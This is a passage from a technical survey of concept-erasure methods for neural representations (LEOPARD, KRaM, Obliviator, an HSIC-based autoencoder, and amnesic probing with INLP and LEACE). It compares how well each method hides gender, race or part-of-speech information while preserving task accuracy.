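The batch size matters too, because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the MMD. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced the batch size from 8,192 to 512, gender accuracy after cascaded LEOPARD at $r = 150$ rose from 55.9% to 63.8%.

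Cascaded LEOPARD improved fairness before it had fully hidden gender. After it removed 518 dimensions, the averaged true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.156 to 0.106, and the correlation between the gap and the share of women in a profession fell from 0.84 to 0.13. A classifier could still predict gender with 59.7% accuracy.

At $r = 150$, LEOPARD also did better than two learned nonlinear erasers, which Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented. FaRM left gender accuracy at 58.8% and profession accuracy at 55.6%, and its kernel-based successor KRaM left them at 56.4% and 51.4%.

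FaRM scores higher than LEOPARD on the paper's other measure, minimum description length (MDL), but this is poor evidence that FaRM hides the concept better. MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the concept labels with the help of a classifier's predictions, so a higher number is supposed to mean better erasure. For 100,000 biographies, FaRM scored 237 kilobits and LEOPARD 192. A code that ignored the vectors would need only about one bit per biography, or 100 kilobits in total. Both scores are well above that, which suggests that the classifiers were overfitting and making confident mistakes.

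### Tweets

The third dataset, DIAL, contains about 176,000 tweets labelled for sentiment and dialect, like those in the INLP experiments. Dialect serves as a proxy for race. The 300-dimensional vectors came from DeepMoji, a network fine-tuned for sentiment. Both labels were balanced, so guessing would score 50% on either task.

| Kept ($r$) | Removed ($K$) | Dialect, standard | Sentiment, standard | Dialect, cascaded | Sentiment, cascaded |
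|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 25 | 86.3% | 75.5% | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| 200 | 100 | 84.8% | 75.2% | 83.1% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 200 | 78.9% | 74.4% | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 250 | 70.2% | 71.6% | 67.6% | 71.8% |
| 25 | 275 | 61.1% | 68.4% | 62.4% | 72.8% |
| 15 | 285 | 56.8% | 67.4% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Before erasure, the classifiers scored 88.0% for dialect and 75.8% for sentiment. LEACE lowered dialect accuracy only to 84.5%. Deleting the class means first, which helped a lot with gender, made little difference here. FaRM and KRaM both did better than any LEOPARD projection, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger accept that linear projections don't work well for concepts encoded nonlinearly, and suggest combining their loss with a nonlinear eraser.

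### Stronger classifiers and nonlinear erasers

The dimension counts above may be too low because they depend on fairly weak test classifiers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) warn that scikit-learn's default network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, underestimates how much of the concept remains. They used five hidden layers of 128 units, trained each classifier three times and reported the highest accuracy.

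Simai and colleagues' own eraser is nonlinear. It trains one network to compress each vector into a code that is nearly independent of the concept, and a second to reconstruct the original vector from the code and the concept label. Unlike LEOPARD's loss, this objective directly rewards keeping everything except the concept. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, it kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%. Cascaded LEOPARD had kept profession accuracy at 65.5% with a similar gender accuracy, measured with a weaker classifier. The two experiments differ in other details, but Simai and colleagues also tested LEOPARD in their own comparison and found that their method had a better trade-off. Much of LEOPARD's loss of profession accuracy therefore seems to come from its restriction to linear projections or from its objective, rather than from hiding gender itself.

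## KRaM and Obliviator: erasure by learned nonlinear maps

LEOPARD uses a projection, which can only remove fixed directions from the vectors, and it had to remove hundreds of them before a neural network could no longer predict gender from BERT's vectors. KRaM (2023), Obliviator (2026) and an autoencoder method from October 2026 replace the projection with a neural network, which can also change the vectors nonlinearly. All three train this network by optimizing a formula computed directly from the vectors and the concept labels, rather than by training it against a predictor.

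### How KRaM measures space

KRaM, the method of *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, is based on the rate-distortion function from information theory. This is the number of bits needed to transmit a vector if the receiver accepts an error of size $\epsilon$. For $n$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each, stacked as the rows of a matrix $Z$, KRaM uses the formula for normally distributed data:

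$$R(Z) = \tfrac12 \log_2\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top\Big).$$

The result measures how much space the vectors fill, so it is larger when they spread over many directions than when they bunch along a few.

The kernel in KRaM compares concept labels, whereas the kernels in LEOPARD and the 2022 kernel game compare representations. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity between the labels of examples $i$ and $j$. KRaM multiplies each entry of $ZZ^\top$ by the matching entry of $K$:

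$$R(Z \mid K) = \tfrac12 \log_2\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top \odot K\Big).$$

For a concept with separate categories, $K_{ij}$ is 1 if two examples share a label and 0 otherwise. The zeros remove all products between classes, and $R(Z\mid K)$ becomes a sum with one term for the space that each class fills on its own. The network then learns to maximize

$$R(Z \mid K) - \lambda\,\lvert R(Z) - b\rvert ,$$

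where $b$ is the space that the original vectors filled and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The first term pushes members of the same class apart. The second keeps the total space roughly constant, so a class can spread out only by moving into space that other classes occupy. Without the second term, the network could enlarge the whole space and leave the classes separate, or shrink it, which would destroy most of the other information. When the researchers raised the target size of the space for GloVe vectors, gender became easier to predict.

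Four unit vectors in the plane, two per class, illustrate what the objective rewards. With $\epsilon^2 = 1/2$, the coefficient of $ZZ^\top$ is 1.

| First class | Second class | $R(Z)$ | $R(Z\mid K)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ twice | $(0,1)$ twice | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ | 1.58 | 2.00 |

The second row hides the label completely, because both classes contain the same vectors. The third row gets the same score, yet a linear classifier can separate its classes perfectly by the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. The formula depends only on the squares and products of coordinates within each class, and these don't change if every vector in a class flips its sign. An optimal score doesn't even guarantee linear guardedness, so evidence that KRaM erases a concept has to come from test classifiers.

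### What KRaM hides and keeps

The KRaM paper introduces an alignment score to measure what an eraser keeps when there is no second task to test. The score is the average overlap between a vector's neighbours before and after erasure, and the LEOPARD experiments later used it too. In a simulation that deleted one direction after another from random data, the score had a correlation of 0.99 with task accuracy. But a nonlinear map can rearrange neighbours without destroying information, so a low score doesn't prove that information was lost.

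The GloVe experiment compared KRaM with INLP, R-LACE and the kernel game. The test classifier was scikit-learn's standard neural network. Rank is the number of dimensions that the erased vectors span.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Alignment | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 1.00 | 300 |
| Random vectors | 50.2% | 0.50 | 300 |
| INLP | 86.3% | 0.85 | 210 |
| R-LACE | 95.5% | 0.93 | 300 |
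| Kernel game | 63.5% | 0.62 | 100 |
| FaRM | 53.9% | 0.65 | 247 |
| KRaM with a linear map | 67.0% | 0.73 | 130 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 246 |

KRaM hid gender best, but it was only slightly better than FaRM, the earlier rate-distortion method, and the two had the same alignment. On tweets encoded by BERT, both reduced the accuracy of predicting race from 87.7% to about 54%, but sentiment accuracy was higher with FaRM (74.8%) than with KRaM (72.4%). Race accuracy was still 69.5% after INLP and 80.1% after the kernel game. The label kernel therefore seems to add little for categorical concepts.

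The 63.5% for the kernel game is hard to reconcile with the game's original experiments, where a neural network still predicted gender with 97% accuracy. A rank of 100 would make sense if the comparison used approximate kernel features without mapping them back to 300 coordinates, but this is a guess. R-LACE's rank is also odd, because a projection that deletes at least one of 300 directions has a rank of at most 299. The comparison may have used R-LACE's matrix before its final rounding.

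The table also shows why rank is a poor measure of damage here. A nonlinear map can move distant words together or neighbours apart, and its outputs may still span nearly every dimension. Even random vectors, which contain nothing of the original, have full rank. The linear version of KRaM spans 130 dimensions and preserves neighbours better than the nonlinear version, which spans 246. Two-stage LEOPARD deleted 175 dimensions to reach a similar gender accuracy, but it preserved neighbours better than KRaM. Its correlation with human similarity ratings was also higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.48 for KRaM.

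### Concepts that are numbers

A kernel over labels can also handle continuous concepts. KRaM computes $K_{ij}$ with a Gaussian function of the difference between two labels, so the objective pushes two examples apart more strongly the closer their labels are. In the experiments, INLP and R-LACE needed the labels to be binned first.

The evidence that this works better than binning is weak. In an artificial test, the concept $a$ was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each representation had 100 independent coordinates with mean $a$ and variance $a$. A neural network predicting $a$ had a mean squared error of 0.006 before erasure, 0.084 after INLP and 0.109 after KRaM. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of $1/12 \approx 0.083$, so INLP had already reached the target, and with a higher alignment than KRaM (0.85, compared with 0.67). The KRaM paper treats the highest error as the best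 erasure, but an error above 0.083 means that the test network overfitted, as it did on random vectors, where the error was 0.174.

INLP's result probably overstates its success too. If an eraser deletes only the direction in which the mean changes, 99 coordinates with variance $a$ remain, and the average of their squares estimates $a$ with a mean squared error of about 0.007. INLP may have deleted more directions, but its high alignment suggests that much of the space remained. The test network apparently failed to use the vectors' lengths.

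KRaM was also tested on census and survey data for 1,994 US communities, where the concept was the share of African-American residents. KRaM raised the error in predicting this share from 0.030 to 0.104 and the error in predicting violent crime from 0.046 to 0.069. With INLP, the errors were 0.056 and 0.055, respectively. In a third experiment, the concept was a list of six scores for the religions mentioned in an online comment. KRaM made these scores harder to predict from GPT-3.5 embeddings, while accuracy in detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

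### Obliviator's measure of dependence

Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues introduced, minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC extends the cross-covariance to kernel features. One kernel supplies features for the representations and another for the labels, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances between the two sets of features. On $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

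where $K$ and $L$ are the Gram matrices of the representations and the labels, and $H = I - \frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ centres the features. With characteristic kernels, the true HSIC is zero only if representation and label are independent, in which case no classifier can predict the label.

For a concept with two labels, HSIC is a fixed multiple of the squared MMD that LEOPARD minimizes. If the label kernel is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, and the class shares are $p_0$ and $p_1$, then

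$$\mathrm{HSIC} = 2\,p_0^2\,p_1^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 .$$

When the classes are equally common, the factor is $1/8$, so the squared MMD of 0.450 in the earlier one-dimensional example corresponds to an HSIC of 0.056. LEOPARD and Obliviator thus have the same target for gender, but they differ in the maps they allow and in whether the loss rewards keeping other information.

Obliviator works in rounds. Let $X$ be the original representation, $X_i$ the input to round $i$, $C$ the concept and $Y$ an optional task label. Each round has two steps:

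1. A small neural network with one hidden layer learns to turn $X_i$ into a vector $Z$ that minimizes
$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, X) - \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, X_i) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, Y).$$
2. The algorithm expands $Z$ into approximate RBF kernel features and discards every direction that covaries with the concept. From the rest it keeps the directions that covary most with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$, and the components along them become the input to the next round.

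In supervised use, the user supplies task labels $Y$, such as professions. In unsupervised use, the terms with $Y$ drop out, and dependence on $X$ and $X_i$ is the only proxy for the information worth keeping.

Like the kernel game, the second step deletes the difference between the class means in feature space. But Obliviator uses the remaining features as its new vector, so it never has to find a pre-image. By the equal-means theorem, the output of every round is linearly guarded on the data used for fitting. The next network works on the remaining nonlinear dependence. Akbari and colleagues also trained a single network on the same loss without rounds. With either one or four hidden layers, the accuracy of predicting gender from its output stopped falling and began to oscillate before it reached majority accuracy.

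### The cost of the last few points

Akbari and colleagues measured how accurately the concept and task could be predicted after each round, which gives a curve instead of a single result. On biographies and tweets encoded by BERT, Obliviator reduced concept accuracy in every setting to nearly that of always guessing the most common class. The best of the earlier methods tested, which included INLP and KRaM, stayed 8 to 12 points above that baseline when BERT was frozen and Obliviator had no task labels, and 12 to 14 points above it when BERT was fine-tuned and Obliviator had task labels. These experiments didn't include the kernel game.

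The task labels mattered most when information about the task made up a small part of a vector. On frozen BERT vectors, supervised erasure preserved far more accuracy than unsupervised erasure in predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. The gap was smaller for predicting which of 28 professions a biography describes, perhaps because profession accounts for more of the variation in those vectors.

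An experiment on tweets shows how the loss of task accuracy from erasure depends on the association between concept and task. The experiment used unsupervised erasure and varied the share of African American English among the happy tweets, with the complementary share among the sad ones. The table gives sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure, with the true-positive-rate gap in brackets.

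| Share in happy tweets | Before erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% (0.136) | 75.3% (0.103) | 74.8% (0.092) | 74.5% (0.091) |
| 60% | 75.6% (0.241) | 74.7% (0.132) | 72.9% (0.095) | 69.6% (0.105) |
| 70% | 74.2% (0.321) | 73.9% (0.299) | 68.8% (0.125) | 62.8% (0.092) |
| 80% | 72.4% (0.382) | 70.4% (0.235) | 64.1% (0.092) | 57.8% (0.092) |

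Hiding race reduced sentiment accuracy by less than one point when the shares were balanced, but by almost 15 points with an 80% share. At the 80% share, the gap between the two dialects stopped shrinking once race accuracy had fallen to 65%. The final ten points of erasure reduced sentiment accuracy by another six points, so a user who mainly wants a smaller gap could stop at 65%.

Removing the last few points of gender accuracy also takes the most computing time. On frozen BERT vectors of the biographies, unsupervised Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender.

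### Do better models lose less?

Akbari and colleagues ran the biography experiment on frozen BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B models. GPT-2's trade-off curve was close to BERT's. Llama and DeepSeek kept more profession accuracy at each level of gender accuracy, and supervised erasure on DeepSeek lowered gender accuracy to the majority-class rate with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They interpret this to mean that more capable models separate gender and profession better, so the trade-off reflects what a model has learned as well as the real-world link between the two.

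This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. The vectors also grew from 768 numbers in BERT and GPT-2 to 2,048 in Llama and 4,096 in DeepSeek, and BERT's came from a single marker, while the others were averages over all tokens. The pattern doesn't hold for every eraser. INLP and FaRM did about as well on Llama as on BERT, and KRaM preserved less profession accuracy on DeepSeek than on Llama.

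Later results from Simai and colleagues weaken the claim further. When their method reduced gender accuracy to 56% or 57%, profession accuracy fell from about 80.5% to 74% on BERT and from 84.8% to 76.3% on DeepSeek, so DeepSeek remained more accurate but lost slightly more. In the same comparison, Obliviator's profession accuracy on BERT was 56% without task labels and 61% with them. On DeepSeek it was between roughly 50% and 70%, so at least one version did worse on the more capable model.

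At one stage of erasure on fine-tuned BERT, Obliviator's output consisted of only three numbers, from which classifiers predicted profession with about 85% accuracy and gender with about 60%. Measured by removed rank, 765 of 768 dimensions were gone, but that count doesn't show which information survived. Three numbers can still separate 28 professions because each is a nonlinear function of the whole input. They can't preserve everything else in a biography, and profession accuracy doesn't measure that loss.

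### An autoencoder with a conditional guarantee

The nonlinear eraser of Simai and colleagues, which did better than LEOPARD, is an autoencoder with a 512-dimensional code $Z$. Training minimizes the decoder's squared error in reconstructing $X$ from $Z$ and the concept label $C$, plus a multiple of $\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C)$. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

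Reconstruction replaces Obliviator's reward for a high HSIC between $Z$ and $X$. Simai and colleagues point out that HSIC does not measure how much information is preserved. For example, multiplying every code by a small number brings HSIC close to zero, even though the multiplication is reversible. Obliviator normalizes its vectors to prevent this, but its measure still depends on the choice of kernel.

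The guarantee requires four conditions:

- The representation is a one-to-one function of the concept and a remainder $U$, which is independent of the concept.
- The decoder reconstructs every representation exactly.
- The code is exactly independent of the concept.
- The variables are discrete.

The third condition alone makes the concept unpredictable for every classifier. What the theorem adds is that no other independent code computed from $X$ contains more information about $X$. For any such code,

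$$I(X;Z) = H(X\mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C).$$

Here $I(X;Z)$ is the information that the code contains about the representation, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the eraser. The second can't be negative and is zero if the decoder is perfect.

However, a code that reaches this maximum may not be useful. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women in a dataset are nurses and the rest are surgeons. Let the code be 1 for male surgeons and female nurses, and 0 for everyone else. It meets every condition, because it is independent of gender and reveals the profession when combined with gender. Yet a classifier that receives only the code can't predict the profession better than chance. The theorem guarantees that someone who also knows the concept can recover the remaining information. Simai and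 colleagues' result on converting one concept value into another relies on an added assumption that rules out such symmetries, but the erasure theorem doesn't include it.

Real data also violate the first condition, since profession and gender are correlated. In a simulation that increased the dependence between the concept and one of three hidden features, a classifier's accuracy on the concept stayed near chance. The code gradually lost the dependent feature and kept the other two.

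On real data, the method did better than the earlier ones. On BERT's vectors of the biographies, its profession accuracy was 13 points higher than supervised Obliviator's at a similar gender accuracy, although it used no profession labels. INLP and KRaM left gender more predictable or lost more profession accuracy. On tweets, the method preserved mentions as well as supervised Obliviator did, and preserved sentiment better at low race accuracy. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so they are somewhat optimistic.

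Simai and colleagues also report that 500 passes through the biographies took 549 seconds, while 15 rounds of Obliviator took 1,506. That advantage may depend on the implementation, because Akbari and colleagues had completed the same unsupervised erasure in 483 seconds on an older graphics processor.

Even a code of 512 numbers, far larger than Obliviator's three, can lose information that a language model needs. In a separate experiment on toxic text, Simai and colleagues replaced the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded versions at every step of generation. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the unmodified model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. The same breakdown occurred when the decoder received the original concept label, so the cause was reconstruction error rather than the change of concept. A larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions in each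 prompt, brought perplexity down to 10.9.

### How strong were the test classifiers?

None of these methods trains against a classifier, so the test classifier doesn't have to be stronger than one used in training. It still has to be strong enough to detect information about the concept that the kernel measure missed. KRaM's original experiments tested only with scikit-learn's standard network. Akbari and colleagues later predicted the concept with high accuracy after KRaM had been applied, which suggests that this network was too weak.

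Akbari and colleagues tested every eraser with ten classifiers and reported the highest accuracy among them. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven were SVMs with RBF kernels at different settings. After erasure by a single deep network, the neural classifiers predicted gender at chance, while one SVM was still about 80% accurate. The neural classifiers reached a similar accuracy when the researchers reduced the dimension of the erased vectors, so they had failed earlier because the vectors were hard to train on. Against Obliviator, several random forests and a network with five hidden layers recovered less than the original ten classifiers.

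For the autoencoder, the most accurate type of classifier varied with the data. On the tweets labelled for mentions, where guessing gives 50.1%, a neural network with four hidden layers predicted race with 52.9% accuracy and an SVM with 56.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar examples, reached 57.3%.

Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without a classifier, by comparing the HSIC between codes and labels on held-out tweets with the values after shuffling the labels. With 1,000 tweets per test, they detected no dependence in any of 20 tests on either tweet dataset. With 5,000, they detected it in 13 of 20 tests on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other, where chance would produce about one. The codes were therefore not independent of race, and the guarantee's third condition failed on both datasets, although the remaining dependence was so small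 that detecting it took thousands of examples.

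## Low-rank erasure as a test of whether a model uses a concept

If a classifier can predict a concept from a model's vectors, the vectors contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, one can erase the concept partway through the model, run the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues call this test amnesic probing.

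### The inference and its two controls

The main experiments tested how BERT predicts words. They used INLP to erase a linguistic property from the last layer's vectors, then passed the result to the layer that picks a word. Before erasure, BERT's accuracy was 94% when the word was visible in the input and 57% when it was masked. If accuracy falls after erasure, the property may have helped. If it hardly changes, BERT presumably didn't rely on the property at that point.

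Any large edit can harm a model, so the first control deletes the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses a property only if erasing it does more damage than this random deletion. For coarse parts of speech (12 categories such as noun and verb), accuracy on visible words fell to 61.9% after INLP deleted 264 directions and to 89.7% after 264 random directions were deleted. Erasing information about whether a word begins a phrase raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%, although a linear classifier could read that property with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, how well a classifier could read a property was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasing it.

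The second control restores the property by appending a learned code for the correct label to each erased vector and retraining the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for types of grammatical dependency, so INLP had removed other information too when erasing dependency types. Even a full recovery is not conclusive, because the retrained layer may also learn to compensate for unrelated damage.

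The mistakes after erasure also form a pattern that general damage would be unlikely to produce. With words masked and part-of-speech information erased, BERT's accuracy on determiners fell from 82% to 17%, while random deletion left it at 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. The model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before erasure.

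### How the removed rank affects the evidence

If a model's behaviour changes after an eraser deletes 50 dimensions, the cause could be anything those dimensions encode, whereas a change after deleting one dimension has far fewer possible explanations. But if the model performs as well as before, deleting more dimensions makes it more credible that they encoded nothing important, as when BERT lost 36 dimensions for phrase beginnings without performing worse.

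Deleting random directions doesn't fully control for INLP's extra deletions. Most random directions don't carry the information a model needs, but INLP picks directions that correlate with the concept, and these are likely to carry related information.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with different erasers. The table shows the results for visible words, on which the unedited model scored 94.1%.

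| Property | Eraser | Directions | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type (41 classes) | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
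| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. One of these was fine parts of speech, for which the original study had found a clear effect. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to random factors that made INLP run for more rounds. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three properties. They also did better when the researchers restored the labels. For dependency types, accuracy recovered to about 97% with either method and to 87% with INLP. The figures come from single runs, though the researchers say repeated runs gave similar results.

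INLP's failure is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because the control deleted more than INLP did. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions deletes everything, and the model then predicts the same word every time. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them deletes less. In the masked version, removing 738 directions for dependency types lowered the measured rank by 425 and left accuracy at 17.0%, while removing 900 directions for fine-grained parts of speech lowered the rank by 440 and left accuracy at 13.9%. In the original masked experiments, BERT still scored 24.7% after losing 675 random directions, so INLP would probably have passed against a control of equal rank.

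The low-rank erasers avoid this problem. Deleting 12 to 45 random directions lowered performance by at most 0.4 points, so almost the whole drop depends on which directions the eraser removes. These erasers also give a much smaller estimate than INLP of how much BERT relies on the concept. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

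Mean projection and LEACE delete the same subspace when fitted to the same data, so the gap between them can't come from the number of directions removed. LEACE moves the vectors less, and the frozen layers that follow are sensitive to the difference. In the masked experiments on dependency types, the average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors was 0.89 for LEACE, 0.81 for mean projection and 0.97 for random deletion. The random control therefore matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead matches its random erasures to LEACE by energy, the squared length they remove.

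The choice of eraser can change the layer at which a concept seems to matter most. *LEACE* compared two erasers by removing parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, again with visible words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak at layer 11 using INLP, but they subtracted the effect of random deletion, which may explain the disagreement.

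### When later layers can still read the concept

A model may still use a concept even if its behaviour doesn't change after linear erasure. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may use information that a linear eraser leaves behind, as neural networks did with gender after R-LACE.

Later layers can also make the remaining information linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, classifiers on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found the same effect with LEACE at rank 1. A linear probe one attention sub-layer after the edit could read an object's spatial extent almost as well as without erasure.

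One response is to erase the concept at every layer, as in the LLaMA experiment. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. The method fits an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited vectors through that layer, fits the next eraser to the result, and repeats this for the remaining layers. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model could miss the concept, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

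The size of scrubbing's effect on prediction is hard to interpret. After SAL scrubbed part-of-speech information, all seven language models tested predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. With LEACE, three of the four Pythia models also did worse than that baseline. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so some of the drop in performance probably comes from giving the layers vectors unlike any they normally receive.

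### Tests on recent models

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether speech language models rely on an internal transcript of what they hear. Erasing text information from Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with LEACE reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.3% on every task. Random erasure of the same dimension lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 4 points on news classification and 1.5 on sentiment. The contrast is strong evidence that the models need the erased directions. But guessing on a two-way sentiment task would give about 50% accuracy, so a score near zero suggests that the models had stopped giving valid answers. The effect of erasure also depended on how "text" was defined. Ultravox's sentiment accuracy was 63.8% when the erased labels were character sequences aligned with the audio, and 19.4% when they were unordered character counts.

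A smaller experiment shows how erasure can provide evidence against a hypothesis. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter language model at a stage of training when it chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time, below chance. A linear direction in the model's vectors recorded whether a name had appeared before, so it was a plausible cause of the errors. Removing it lowered accuracy further, to 29.0%, so the direction evidently wasn't causing the errors, even though it was readable.

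Erasure can also show that a direction is involved in a computation without showing that it controls the answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a language model's output on pairs of yes/no questions that swap cause and effect. Erasing a direction that encodes which event is the cause collapsed the difference between the two outputs. Shifting the vectors along that direction had no detectable effect on the answers, but inserting the whole hidden state from a matched question did.

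Some studies erase a concept without testing whether the model's behaviour changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) erased the signal that indicates whether a model's answer is correct. R-LACE reduced a classifier's AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 on five models, including Llama-3B and Mistral-7B, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75. The paper concludes that the erased subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. That holds for a linear classifier, but the experiment doesn't show that the models themselves use the subspace.

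Other work uses stricter criteria. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a concept as used only if it is readable, the drop after erasure is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, a confidence interval for the drop excludes zero, and the drop exceeds that from random erasure. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* also checks whether erasure affects the right tasks, and its erasures passed 8 of 11 such checks. Erasing negation from layer 6 of BERT lowered accuracy on one task from 59% to 45.7%.

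It is also unclear what an erased vector represents. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to symptoms, because a patient can lack a symptom. It treats erasure as ill-defined for gender and occupation, which have no "absent" value. The alternative is a counterfactual edit, which changes the concept from one value to another. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that these edits tend to change the concept more completely than removal does, although every method tested had a tradeoff between completeness and preserving other properties.

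### Kumar, Tan and Sharma's objection

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that amnesic probing can indicate that a model uses a concept when it doesn't. They trace the error to the classifier that INLP uses to find directions to remove. They prove that an SVM can give weight to main-task features when these help separate the examples closest to the boundary, even if the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly.

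Four points show the problem. Let $p$ be the concept feature and $m$ the task feature. The points $(p, m) = (1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ have the concept label $+1$, and $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ have the label $-1$. The sign of $p$ gives the concept, and a task classifier uses only the sign of $m$. The boundary $p = 0$ separates the concept classes, but the nearest points are 1 away from it. An SVM's margin objective favors the weights $(1, 1)$, which put every point $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ from the boundary.

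INLP therefore deletes the direction $(1, 1)$, and the task feature becomes $(m-p)/2$, so the frozen task classifier's score now also depends on the concept. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both land on zero, so the classifier can only guess their labels. If all four points are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though it never used the concept before the deletion.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers only on examples with one value of the concept, so the classifiers couldn't have learned to rely on it. They then ran INLP on data in which the concept and the task were correlated. On MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. On an artificial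 dataset, a classifier relied more on the concept when its accuracy first dropped than it had before erasure.

A partial reply is that mean projection and LEACE don't train a classifier. In the four-point example, the class means are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so both methods delete the concept feature and leave $m$ unchanged. R-LACE does train a predictor, but its optimal projection also deletes the difference between the means. *LEACE* accepts the criticism of INLP and presents its method as a way to avoid the damage.

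Correlation is a problem for these methods too. If $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ make up 80% of the examples, the concept and task labels agree 80% of the time, and the class means move to $(1.4, 0.6)$ and $(-1.4, -0.6)$. LEACE then changes the task feature from $m$ to $0.7m - 0.3p$. The task classifier still gets every point right, but its scores change, and in a test based on output probabilities this would count as evidence that it used the concept. Holstege and colleagues developed SPLICE in response to this kind of loss, but it requires the user to specify which task to protect. Kumar and colleagues recommend a more general sanity check, which is to run the same eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept and see whether its behaviour changes.

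### Leakage through a multiclass classifier

A concept erased at the last layer can still be recovered nonlinearly when the model chooses among more than two outputs, as Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Only a linear layer follows the erasure, so each output's score is linear in the vector, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step.

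In the kernel example, the concept label of each of the four points $(\pm1, \pm1)$ is the product of its coordinates. These points are already linearly guarded, but a classifier with four outputs can use the weights $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The output with the highest score identifies the point's quadrant, which reveals the concept label.

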